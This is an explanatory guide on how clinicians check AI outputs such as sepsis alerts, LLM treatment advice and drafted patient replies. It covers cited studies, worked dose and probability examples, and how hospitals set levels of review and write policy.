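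Some software shows suggestions during the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with such help and 62.3% without it. AI can therefore help even if the physician has not committed to a view, though the study did not test whether committing first would have been better.

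A reviewer who cannot form a first judgment because they don't know the subject should ask a colleague who does.

### Checking the data, the claims and the gaps

An AI system can give a wrong answer because its data are wrong or incomplete. The second Epic model uses inputs such as laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Any of these may be out of date, mistyped or missing. On the developer's advice, Wong and colleagues left out scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because such scores vary too much. A nurse should be equally cautious about these early scores.

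The reviewer should also check whether the model's data already contain a colleague's opinion. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's decision to treat a suspected infection. A second doctor who took the score as independent confirmation would count the first doctor's suspicion twice.

The reviewer compares the facts in an LLM's answer with those in the record. One physician in Everett's trial noticed that the AI's answer described the patient as having a fever. In the case description, the patient felt feverish, but the measured temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold for fever of 100.4 °F.

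Few reviewers have time to verify every sentence of a long answer, so they should start with the claims that would change the decision if wrong, such as the diagnosis, drug, dose and urgency. Reviewers should check facts about the patient against the record, and medical facts against a source the AI did not write, such as a current guideline or the hospital's drug reference.

Neither check is enough alone. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), an LLM reviewed the records of 277 patients. It flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but got all the problems and the remedy right in only 46.9% of patients. Errors of context, such as applying a standard guideline without adjusting it for the patient, outnumbered factual errors by six to one, so checking a drug reference would not have revealed most of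 the errors. The model had no access to free-text notes or reference works, and a system with access to them might do better.

Doses need particular care. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free AI tools for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. On average, the answers agreed with the medical literature 63% of the time, and the same tool often gave a different dose when asked again. In one answer, Claude set out a plausible series of equations for a 10 kg child and recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, when the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg. The researchers tested versions from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more accurate, but a reviewer should still look up the dose and repeat the arithmetic. They should also open any source the AI cites, since some citations in the study were invented.

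#### What the answer leaves out

Omissions are probably the more dangerous errors in LLM advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

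The scoring was strict and sometimes counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. However, a separate test had a similar result. All six models in *IatroBench* (2026) scored higher for harm through omission than for harm through bad advice.

A clinician can find omissions by listing what this patient needs and then looking for each item in the answer. Rereading the answer is a poor way to find them. The list might include the most dangerous diagnosis to rule out, allergies, other medicines, necessary tests, and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. The provisional judgment from step 2 is a good start for the list.

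Software that normally raises flags may also show none because its prediction is too uncertain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding uncertain predictions protected clinicians from some wrong advice but led them to miss more conditions. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a blank result means "nothing found" or "too uncertain to show".

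Clinicians should also check the AI's recommendations for anything missing from their own plans, because clinicians leave things out too. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 physicians, whose plans improved with AI help. But the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from the AI, and they would have scored higher if they had included all of its recommendations.

### Deciding, recording and reporting

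Reviewers can change a recommendation as well as accept or reject it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although following the AI every time would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8%. Without AI, physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, but the difference from the 56.3% could be due to chance.

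When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it, for example one with slightly less fluid. This helped, because nearby choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. But physicians still over-relied on the advice. They became more likely to adopt the exact recommendation, and the increase was about the same whether it was good or poor.

A change should be based on the patient's condition. If a physician prefers 50 mg, the AI recommends 100 mg and the physician settles on 75 mg as a compromise, the recommendation has raised the dose without a clinical reason. When the record and the reference don't settle a disagreement, the reviewer needs more information, perhaps from a repeated measurement, the patient or a colleague.

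The clinician should note what the AI recommended, what they decided, and the fact they based the decision on. "Sepsis alert at 14:10. Heart rate normal on repeat, patient alert, no sign of infection. Recheck at 15:00" takes a few seconds to write. The next nurse can see from it what to watch for, and the hospital can later use it to help distinguish sound overrides from wrong ones. Clinicians should also give a reason when they accept an important recommendation, since otherwise agreement looks in the record as if it needed no thought.

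Clinicians have a personal interest in keeping such notes. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, studied simulated consultations with UK clinicians and actors playing patients. Both groups worried about disagreements between the clinician and the AI, and both expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A note preserves the clinician's reasoning, though it doesn't remove that liability.

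Reviewers should report the errors they catch as well as those that reach patients, because the next reviewer may miss the same error. A useful report includes the tool and version, the data it received, its output and the right answer. Reviewers should also note when the software flagged nothing, or the incident will look like human error alone. The Commission asks clinicians to tell their organisation immediately about any risk, near miss or harm, and to contact the patient to limit the effects. In Australia, adverse events involving medical devices also go to the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration.

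### How the checks differ between outputs

| Output | Provisional judgment | Main check | Likely omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked image | Read the whole image with the marks hidden | Examine every mark and the unmarked areas, and compare earlier images | A missed finding, or a disease the software does not look for |
| Risk score or alert | Examine the patient before opening the explanation | Check the age and accuracy of the data and repeat doubtful measurements | A sick patient with no alert |
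| LLM answer | Write down a diagnosis or plan before asking | Check patient facts in the record and doses in a drug reference | A fact missing from the question, another diagnosis, or follow-up |
| Drafted message | Read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is | Compare the advice with the record and current guidance | An emergency, or a question left unanswered |

*AI Consilium* scores an LLM's second opinion separately on its facts, its use of the patient's data, its reasoning, its treatment plan and its safety, among other criteria. A reviewer can do the same, since an answer with the right diagnosis may still propose unsafe treatment.

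#### Drafted messages

Drafted messages look like routine correspondence, so reviewers can easily treat them as a writing task. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccine advice, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

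At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the same figures and adds that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital therefore cannot treat an edit as proof that someone checked the medical content.

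The simulation had no group that wrote replies without AI, so some physicians might have missed the blood clot anyway. Clinicians also seem choosier in real use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes early trials in which clinicians used only about 12% to 20% of the AI drafts. But in one study in the same review, about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

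Before looking at the AI's draft, it is safest to read the patient's message and decide whether the patient needs emergency care, an appointment or only a reply. A physician who had read about the child's symptoms and thought "this could be diabetes, needs to be seen now" would have recognized at once that the draft was wrong. If a draft needs heavy correction, writing the reply from scratch may be quicker. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem in 146,000 portal conversations.

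### Worked example: a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital's software monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, so a patient with an alert has about a 30% chance of sepsis, compared with 5% for all patients. That chance is too low to justify treating every such patient for sepsis without an assessment, but far too high to dismiss the alert unread. Among the 865 patients without an alert, 10 have sepsis, or about one in 87.

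Real alerts may be less reliable. When Wong and colleagues set the second Epic model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis, depending on the health system.

The 30% is an average, and the nurse knows more about the patient than the average shows. Odds offer a way to combine the two. An alert is eight times as common in patients with sepsis (80%) as in those without it (10%), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight:

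odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (0.80 / 0.10)

If the nurse had already put the chance of sepsis at 20%, the odds were 1 to 4. The alert raises them to 8 to 4, a chance of about 67%. If the patient looked well and the nurse had put the chance at 1%, the alert raises it to only about 7%.

The same method shows why a worried nurse should not be reassured when no alert appears. The absence of an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. If the nurse had estimated a patient's chance of sepsis at 20%, it is still about 5%, the same as the average patient's before the software was consulted. These calculations assume that the software adds information the nurse has not already used. If both rely on the same heart rate, the alert should change the nurse's estimate less.

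Suppose the software raises an alert for a man two days after bowel surgery. The nurse confirms that the tool covers adult surgical patients, then goes to see him before opening the explanation. He is sweating and newly confused. The explanation shows that the score used a heart rate and temperature from four hours earlier, so the nurse measures both again and finds they have risen. The software had no record of the confusion. The nurse calls the doctor, reports the alert and the new findings, and records both.

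If the man had looked well and the alert had come from a heart rate taken just after physiotherapy, the nurse could have repeated the measurement and, if it was normal, decided not to call the doctor. The nurse would then have noted the reason and a time to check him again. If the man had been confused but there had been no alert, the nurse should still have called the doctor, and reported the missed case if the man turned out to have sepsis.

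### Worked example: a treatment plan that overlooks the kidneys

A 72-year-old woman has a fracture in her spine, and paracetamol is not controlling the pain. Her physician writes a provisional note, "needs something stronger for a few days, avoid anti-inflammatory drugs". The physician then describes the fracture to an LLM the hospital has approved for treatment questions. It recommends tramadol, an opioid painkiller, at 50 mg every six hours.

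The answer looks sound on first reading. Tramadol is a recognized treatment, the dose is ordinary, and the plan fits the physician's note. A reviewer who checked only whether the drug suited the condition would approve it.

The mistake becomes visible when the physician checks what data the LLM had. The question gave the patient's age and injury but not her weight or kidney function, so the answer is for a typical adult. Her record shows a weight of 50 kg and a blood creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, which is only moderately raised. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, and a standard formula uses it to estimate how well they are working:

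creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

The factor of 0.85 applies to women. For this patient the result is 68 × 50 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.6), or about 25 mL/min.

The physician next checks the dose against a trusted source. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) includes a rule that older adults with a clearance below 30 mL/min need a lower dose of immediate-release tramadol. The US prescribing information advises 12 hours between doses at that level. The LLM's plan would give her the drug twice as often, so it could accumulate and make her dangerously drowsy or slow her breathing.

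The physician could also give the LLM the missing figures and ask again, which may well help. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, gave four LLMs complete kidney data and the relevant thresholds, and the models found at least 97% of the missing prescriptions for two kidney-protecting drugs. But the new answer would need checking too. In the study with the tramadol rule, one model wrongly recommended a lower dose for a patient whose clearance was 52 mL/min.

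Looking for omissions turns up a bigger problem. The patient's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL three months ago, and the LLM could not have known that her kidney function had declined. When the physician asks what else she takes, she mentions ibuprofen from the pharmacy, which can damage the kidneys and does not appear in her record. Because her creatinine may still be rising, her true clearance could be even lower than 25 mL/min. The physician consults a pharmacist, keeps the drug but halves the daily dose, and arranges another blood test. The note reads:

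> The LLM suggested tramadol 50 mg every 6 hours. I had not given it her kidney function. Her creatinine is 1.6, up from 1.0 three months ago, and her estimated clearance is 25 mL/min. I changed the dose to 50 mg every 12 hours after checking the drug reference and speaking to the pharmacist. She has been taking ibuprofen and will stop. I will repeat her creatinine in two days. She and her daughter know to call for help if she becomes drowsy or confused or her breathing slows.

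The physician also reports the near miss, even though the incomplete question contributed to it. The hospital may be able to set the tool to require kidney function before it suggests a dose.

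## How to design the workflow so that review works

Even a clinician who follows every step will miss some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones. Review helps patients only if it prevents more harm than it causes. A department can estimate both amounts before deciding which outputs its staff should review and how thoroughly.

### When review prevents more errors than it adds

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Without review, staff would act on all 50. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones corrects 30 and leaves 20.

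The same reviewer will also override some correct recommendations. Rejecting 2% of the 950 adds 19 errors, for a total of 39. Rejecting 4% adds 38, for a total of 58, which is worse than no review.

| Correct recommendations rejected | Errors the reviewer missed | Errors the reviewer added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |

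Review breaks even when the reviewer adds as many errors as they remove:

950 × wrongful override rate = 50 × 0.60

The break-even rate is therefore 30/950, or about 3.2%. For any AI system and reviewer, the formula is:

break-even rate = catch rate × AI error rate / (1 − AI error rate)

The break-even rate falls as the AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who still caught 60% of the errors would break even by wrongly overriding 0.6% of the correct recommendations. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, the pathologists departed from only 27 of the AI's 120 wrong outputs. Even if all 27 diagnoses were right, wrongly overriding about one in 190 of the correct outputs would have cancelled the benefit.

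In other words, review reduces the number of errors if more than half of the overrides are right. At the 2% rate, 30 of the 49 overrides are right (61%), and at the 4% rate, 30 of the 68 are right (44%). A hospital can check this without knowing how many errors the AI makes in total, by having experts examine a sample of overrides.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight. If missing a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as a wrongful override, the break-even rate rises fivefold, to about 16%. This might apply to chest X-rays, where a missed cancer is much worse than a needless CT scan. In other settings, the wrongful override can be the more harmful error. A nurse who wrongly overrides a sepsis alert may leave a dying patient untreated, so the break-even rate there is much lower.

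Review also takes time. At three minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 50 hours. With a 2% wrongful override rate, they prevent 11 errors, or one for every four and a half hours of work. That much time is worth spending to prevent a dangerous drug dose, but not a clumsy sentence in an appointment letter.

These figures apply when a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right decision. If the replacement is sometimes wrong, review helps less.

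### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

In some experiments, AI systems now make far fewer diagnostic errors than the physicians who might be asked to review them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2026, announced one such result from a study in *Science*. The study tested MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents to question a patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis.

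IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. The tests MAI-DxO chose cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as those the physicians chose.

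Most of this ability came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and Microsoft's coordination added only about four points. So a hospital may face the same problem with an ordinary chatbot.

Trials that pair physicians with an AI system show whether the physicians improve its performance. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory.

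*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions about what to do for a patient, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule found by chance. In the study, 92 physicians worked through five written cases with no single right answer, and half of the physicians could use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone and better than those without it.

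| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |

Physicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these trials, although only the first shows a large gap. The management trial is too imprecise to show whether physicians improved on the AI, since its results are compatible with physicians lowering the AI's score by nine points or raising it by seven. Its scoring also gave credit for good suggestions without deducting any for bad ones, which favours the long answers that LLMs tend to write. A physician who removed a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4's answer would not have raised the score.

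Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each management case than those without it. In the diagnostic trial, they averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, but that difference could be due to chance. A hospital should not assume that reviewing an AI's answer is quicker than working without one.

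#### How a weaker diagnostician can still help

Suppose a physician as accurate as those in Microsoft's emergency cases reviews a system as accurate as MAI-DxO, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 patients, only the AI would be right in about 427 cases, and only the physician in about 92. A physician who disagreed with the AI, and had no other evidence about who was right, should therefore expect to be wrong more than four times out of five. That share would be even higher if both tend to fail on the same hard cases.

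But if the physician could recognize half of those 92 patients and otherwise accept the AI's diagnosis, accuracy would rise from about 80% to 85%. To recognize them, the physician needs some reason to think the AI is wrong in a particular case, beyond having reached a different diagnosis.

The best reason to override the AI is usually a fact it did not have, such as the patient's kidney function in the tramadol example. When the AI diagnoses more accurately than the reviewer, the workflow should direct the reviewer's time to the data, the patient and any omissions. A reviewer who disagrees only with the diagnosis should seek a specialist's opinion or another test before overriding.

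### The argument for reviewing less

If a reviewer's overrides are wrong more often than right, and the errors are about equally serious, patients would do better if the reviewer accepted every recommendation. The hospital would also save 50 hours per 1,000 recommendations, which staff could spend with patients. On this argument, insisting on review in such tasks protects the idea of human control but leaves patients worse off. The argument gets stronger as AI improves, and GPT-4, the model used in both of Goh's trials, is now old. There are three main replies.

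MAI-DxO's results come from simulated cases. It questioned a "gatekeeper", a separate AI component that answered from the case record, so it never had to deal with a patient who was confused or left something out. The comparison has also been unfair to physicians. In the version that Microsoft released in June 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), MAI-DxO scored up to 85.5%, and 21 physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that these physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The *Science* study allowed reference materials, but UA.News notes that it left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle such difficult cases.

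This reply is now weaker than it was. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study, also in *Science*, that included real emergency department cases. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected from the medical records that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the illness. But clinicians had examined these patients and written the records. The results are good evidence that AI can interpret a record well, but not that a hospital can do without someone to check whether the record fits the patient. Microsoft plans a test with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative.

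Another reply is that a high average can hide poor performance in unusual patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients are unusual, perhaps because they have a rare disease or are much older than the patients in the AI's training data. They account for 32 of the 50 errors, and the other 900 patients for 18. Consider again the reviewer who catches 60% of errors but wrongly overrides 4% of correct recommendations:

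| Who gets a review | Errors remaining | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | None |
| All 1,000 patients | 58 | 50 hours |
| Only the 100 unusual patients | About 34 | 5 hours |

The same reviewer who did harm by reviewing every patient prevents about a third of the errors by reviewing only the one in ten who are unusual for the tool. So this reply supports selective review more than reviewing everyone. This result requires the hospital to know in advance which patients are unusual, and the reviewer to be as good at judging them as at judging other patients.

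The third reply is about accountability. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis is entitled to an explanation from someone with the power to put things right, and an AI system cannot be struck off or sued. The West Health-Gallup survey also found that patients want a clinician involved. But a clinician who approves hundreds of outputs without reading them gives patients little more than someone to blame. Accountability requires someone to answer for the decision to rely on the tool, and for low-risk outputs that could be the head of the department that chose to use it.

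The law limits how far a hospital can reduce review. A California facility cannot let AI independently perform a function reserved to licensed professionals, and a Texas practitioner has to review every AI-created record. Where the law leaves a choice, reducing review seems justified if the errors are minor and the hospital has measured the AI's accuracy on its own patients, rather than relying only on superior scores in a published experiment.

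### Changing what the reviewer sees

Hospitals can also make reviewers better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, instead of merely more suspicious of all of them.

#### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose. They recruited 72 physicians in Pakistan who had completed at least 10 hours of training in using LLMs. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

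Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first reported ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to give them a realistic expectation of its performance. The second was specific to each case and combined a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. The researchers produced this second cue by averaging the ratings of three LLMs from different model families.

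The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is a useful gain from a change that requires almost no effort from physicians. In the team's earlier trial, which used a different model and different participants, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points.

The 7.6-point gain was measured across both sound and flawed recommendations, so some of it may have come from physicians making better use of good advice. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it did not measure their separate effects. The case-specific signal seems more likely to have helped, because a physician cannot use a general accuracy figure to identify which of six recommendations to doubt.

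A hospital that shows physicians whether three other LLMs approve a recommendation should first test this signal on errors its own tool has made. The other LLMs may catch errors planted for a test more easily than the tool's own errors, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. If all three approved a wrong recommendation, the physician might check it less carefully than with no signal at all.

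#### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another approach is selective prediction, in which the software hides predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves the clinician to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports a test in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

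The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. In the other group, the software replaced doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover the conditions the AI got wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers also deliberately withheld.

| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
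|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, entirely by preventing needless treatment. Clinicians still failed to treat conditions about as often as when they saw wrong predictions, and more often than without AI. This matters because untreated pneumonia may do more harm than unnecessary antibiotics.

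When the AI gave no prediction for a condition, the clinicians seem to have taken this as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the researchers had made them confirm that it was not. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. Compared with working unaided, false negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only two points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group also included more men, physicians and older clinicians.

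Real software would probably perform worse, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong prediction. A hospital's software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it will show some confident mistakes. A hospital that uses selective prediction should make clinicians enter a decision for each withheld condition before they can close the case. Nobody has tested this remedy, but it addresses the error the researchers found.

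#### Requiring an answer first, and showing the reasoning

Software can also hide its recommendation until the clinician has entered an opinion. Saving that first opinion lets a department count how often clinicians changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the recommendation, and how often they did the reverse. The trial by Everett and colleagues does not show that hiding the recommendation first improves accuracy.

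The software should enforce the order, because six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not follow the instructions even in a supervised trial. It should also generate the AI's opinion before it receives the clinician's opinion, so that the AI cannot adapt its answer to it. When the two opinions differ, the software can show the disagreement and the evidence for each side.

The format of the AI's answer also affects how well clinicians review it. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists performed best when the LLM set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors. Step-by-step reasoning may give the reviewer something to check against the image.

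Overriding a recommendation should also take about as much effort as accepting it. If a nurse can accept with one click but has to write a paragraph to override, the extra work encourages acceptance, as it did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. For high-risk decisions, the software could ask for a one-line reason either way.

### Choosing full, sampled or second review

AMIA proposes that the greater the potential harm, the more human oversight a tool needs. A hospital can apply this principle by assigning each kind of output to one of three levels of review:

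- **Full review:** a clinician checks every output before anyone acts on it.
- **Sampled review:** staff use the outputs without individual checks, and a clinician examines a random sample afterwards.
- **Second review:** two clinicians check the output separately before anyone acts on it.

The choice between full and sampled review should depend first on how severe the harm from an error could be and whether anyone could reverse it in time, and then on how reliable the AI is. An AI system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases still needs full review if that error could kill a patient and nobody would notice until too late. High reliability can justify moving an output from full to sampled review only when errors in it would be minor or easy to correct.

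| Output | Likely harm if wrong | Chance to reverse it | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine directions to a clinic | A missed appointment | Good | Sampled |
| Drafted reply about symptoms | Delayed treatment | Good for some patients, poor in an emergency | Full |
| Sepsis alert | Needless treatment, or death if staff dismiss a true alert | A few hours at most | Full, at the bedside |
| Chest X-ray with no marks | A cancer found late | Poor, since nobody may look again | Full |
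| Dose of a highly toxic cancer drug | Severe poisoning | None after the patient receives it | Second |

The level of review should also depend on the patient. If a tool is unreliable in pregnancy, clinicians should review all of its advice for pregnant patients, even if reviewing a sample is enough for everyone else. New tools should start at a higher level of review until the hospital has its own performance figures for them.

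Cases the AI does not flag need a different review method, because a ward cannot keep reassessing every patient who has no sepsis alert. The hospital can instead look back at all patients who turned out to have sepsis and count how many had no alert. This won't help those patients, but nurses can use the count to judge how much to rely on the absence of an alert.

#### How large a sample has to be

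A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors (0.99 to the 100th power). The hospital would need to find no errors in a random sample of about 300 to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

That calculation assumes the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors would need to check about 500 outputs for the same confidence. Clinicians who check samples therefore need more time per output than colleagues doing routine review, and preferably a reliable source for the right answer, such as a later test result.

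#### What second review adds

If one reviewer catches 60% of the 50 errors, 20 remain, and a second reviewer with the same catch rate would leave eight. The second reviewer will probably do less well than that, since the errors the first one missed tend to be harder to catch. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict, to avoid anchoring on it. Disagreements go to a third person or a specialist.

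Second review is expensive, but a hospital can pay for it by reviewing low-risk outputs less. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 recommendations are low-risk, 250 need full review and 50 need a second review:

| Level | Number checked | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (one in ten of 700) | 70 | 3 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Full | 250 | 6 minutes | 25 hours |
| Second | 50 | 10 minutes for each of two clinicians | 16.7 hours |

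The total is about 45 hours, less than the 50 hours needed to give every recommendation three minutes. The recommendations that could do the most harm get at least twice as much time, because a clinician cannot examine a patient or look up a dose in three minutes. Extra time does not guarantee a better review. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists abandoned correct judgments equally often with and without a countdown.

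### Oversight beyond the individual review

A clinician who reviews one output at a time cannot see that a tool misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, or that its accuracy fell after last month's update. AMIA therefore argues that checking outputs is only one of four parts of human oversight. It calls this part the clinical loop, which covers who prompts the tool, how its output appears, and whether clinicians accept, change or reject it.

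In the design loop, clinicians and patients help create and refine the tool. Developers might learn, for example, that nurses need to see how old a blood pressure reading is, or that doctors take a blank result as reassurance. Without this loop, every reviewer has to work around the same badly designed screen on every shift.

In the governance loop, the organisation decides which tools to use, who approves them, what evidence they need and which trade-offs are acceptable. It also chooses the level of review. If a hospital accepts 20 missed errors in exchange for a shorter queue, a named group should make that decision openly, so that it doesn't fall by default to a tired radiologist at the end of a shift.

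The learning loop covers what happens after the tool goes into use. Someone has to monitor its accuracy, including whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and take responsibility when the model changes. AMIA is most concerned about adaptive systems, which keep learning from new cases, so a tool the hospital tested in January may behave differently by June.

AMIA also sets minimum conditions for oversight. Developers should disclose the source and characteristics of the training data and state the tool's limitations, with indications and contraindications like those on a drug label. Humans should review the tool's explanations and documentation rather than leave this entirely to a second AI system. The traffic light in the nudge trial is compatible with human review as long as a physician still makes the decision, but not if a hospital lets a green signal replace the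 review.

Having a clinician in the loop lowers an AI tool's risk only if the clinician catches its errors. A sepsis tool is still dangerous if nurses dismiss its alerts by reflex. AMIA's position misses this condition when it says that the degree of human supervision determines a tool's risk and that tools with a clinician in the loop are generally seen as lower risk. Regulators and hospitals should base the risk level on how many errors reach patients after review. They can estimate this from the AI's error rate and from how often reviewers catch errors and wrongly override correct recommendations.

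AMIA wants these duties set in consistent federal law because it considers oversight by industry or clinicians alone inadequate and expects differing state rules to cause confusion. Hospitals can act before Congress does. For example, when a developer updates a tool, a hospital can go back to reviewing all of its outputs instead of a sample, until a new sample shows that the error rate has not risen.

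## What employer guidance should say and how to check it is followed

Clinicians learn what their employer expects of a review mainly from a written policy, if there is one and they have seen it. In March 2026 the research firm Ipsos asked 355 doctors and nurses about generative AI, and 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Of those who knew of a policy, 51% said it listed approved and unapproved tools, 35% that it covered checking the output, and 22% that it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. About 6% of all respondents therefore knew of a policy that set out these responsibilities.

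### Clauses that staff can follow

Each clause should be specific enough that two people watching the same shift would agree on whether staff had followed it. The vague clauses below fail that test. The usable ones are written for a hypothetical hospital, and a real hospital would have to choose its own times and limits.

| Part of the policy | Vague clause | Clause that staff can follow |
|---|---|---|
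| Approved tools and uses | Staff may use approved AI responsibly. | Staff may use only the tools in the register, for the patients and questions listed there. |
| Named reviewer | A human stays in the loop. | The patient's assigned nurse reviews each sepsis alert. If that nurse is busy, the charge nurse does. |
| Minimum checks | Clinicians must verify AI output carefully. | Before acting on or dismissing a sepsis alert, the nurse examines the patient and repeats any vital sign more than an hour old. |
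| Protected time | Staff should take the time they need. | Rosters allow six minutes for each full review. If the queue exceeds that time, the shift lead adds a reviewer or postpones non-urgent cases. |
| Authority to override | Clinicians retain final responsibility. | A reviewer may reject any recommendation without asking permission. Managers may not penalize the override itself, but the standard of care still applies. |
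| What to record | Document AI use appropriately. | Record the recommendation, the decision and the fact about the patient that decided it. |
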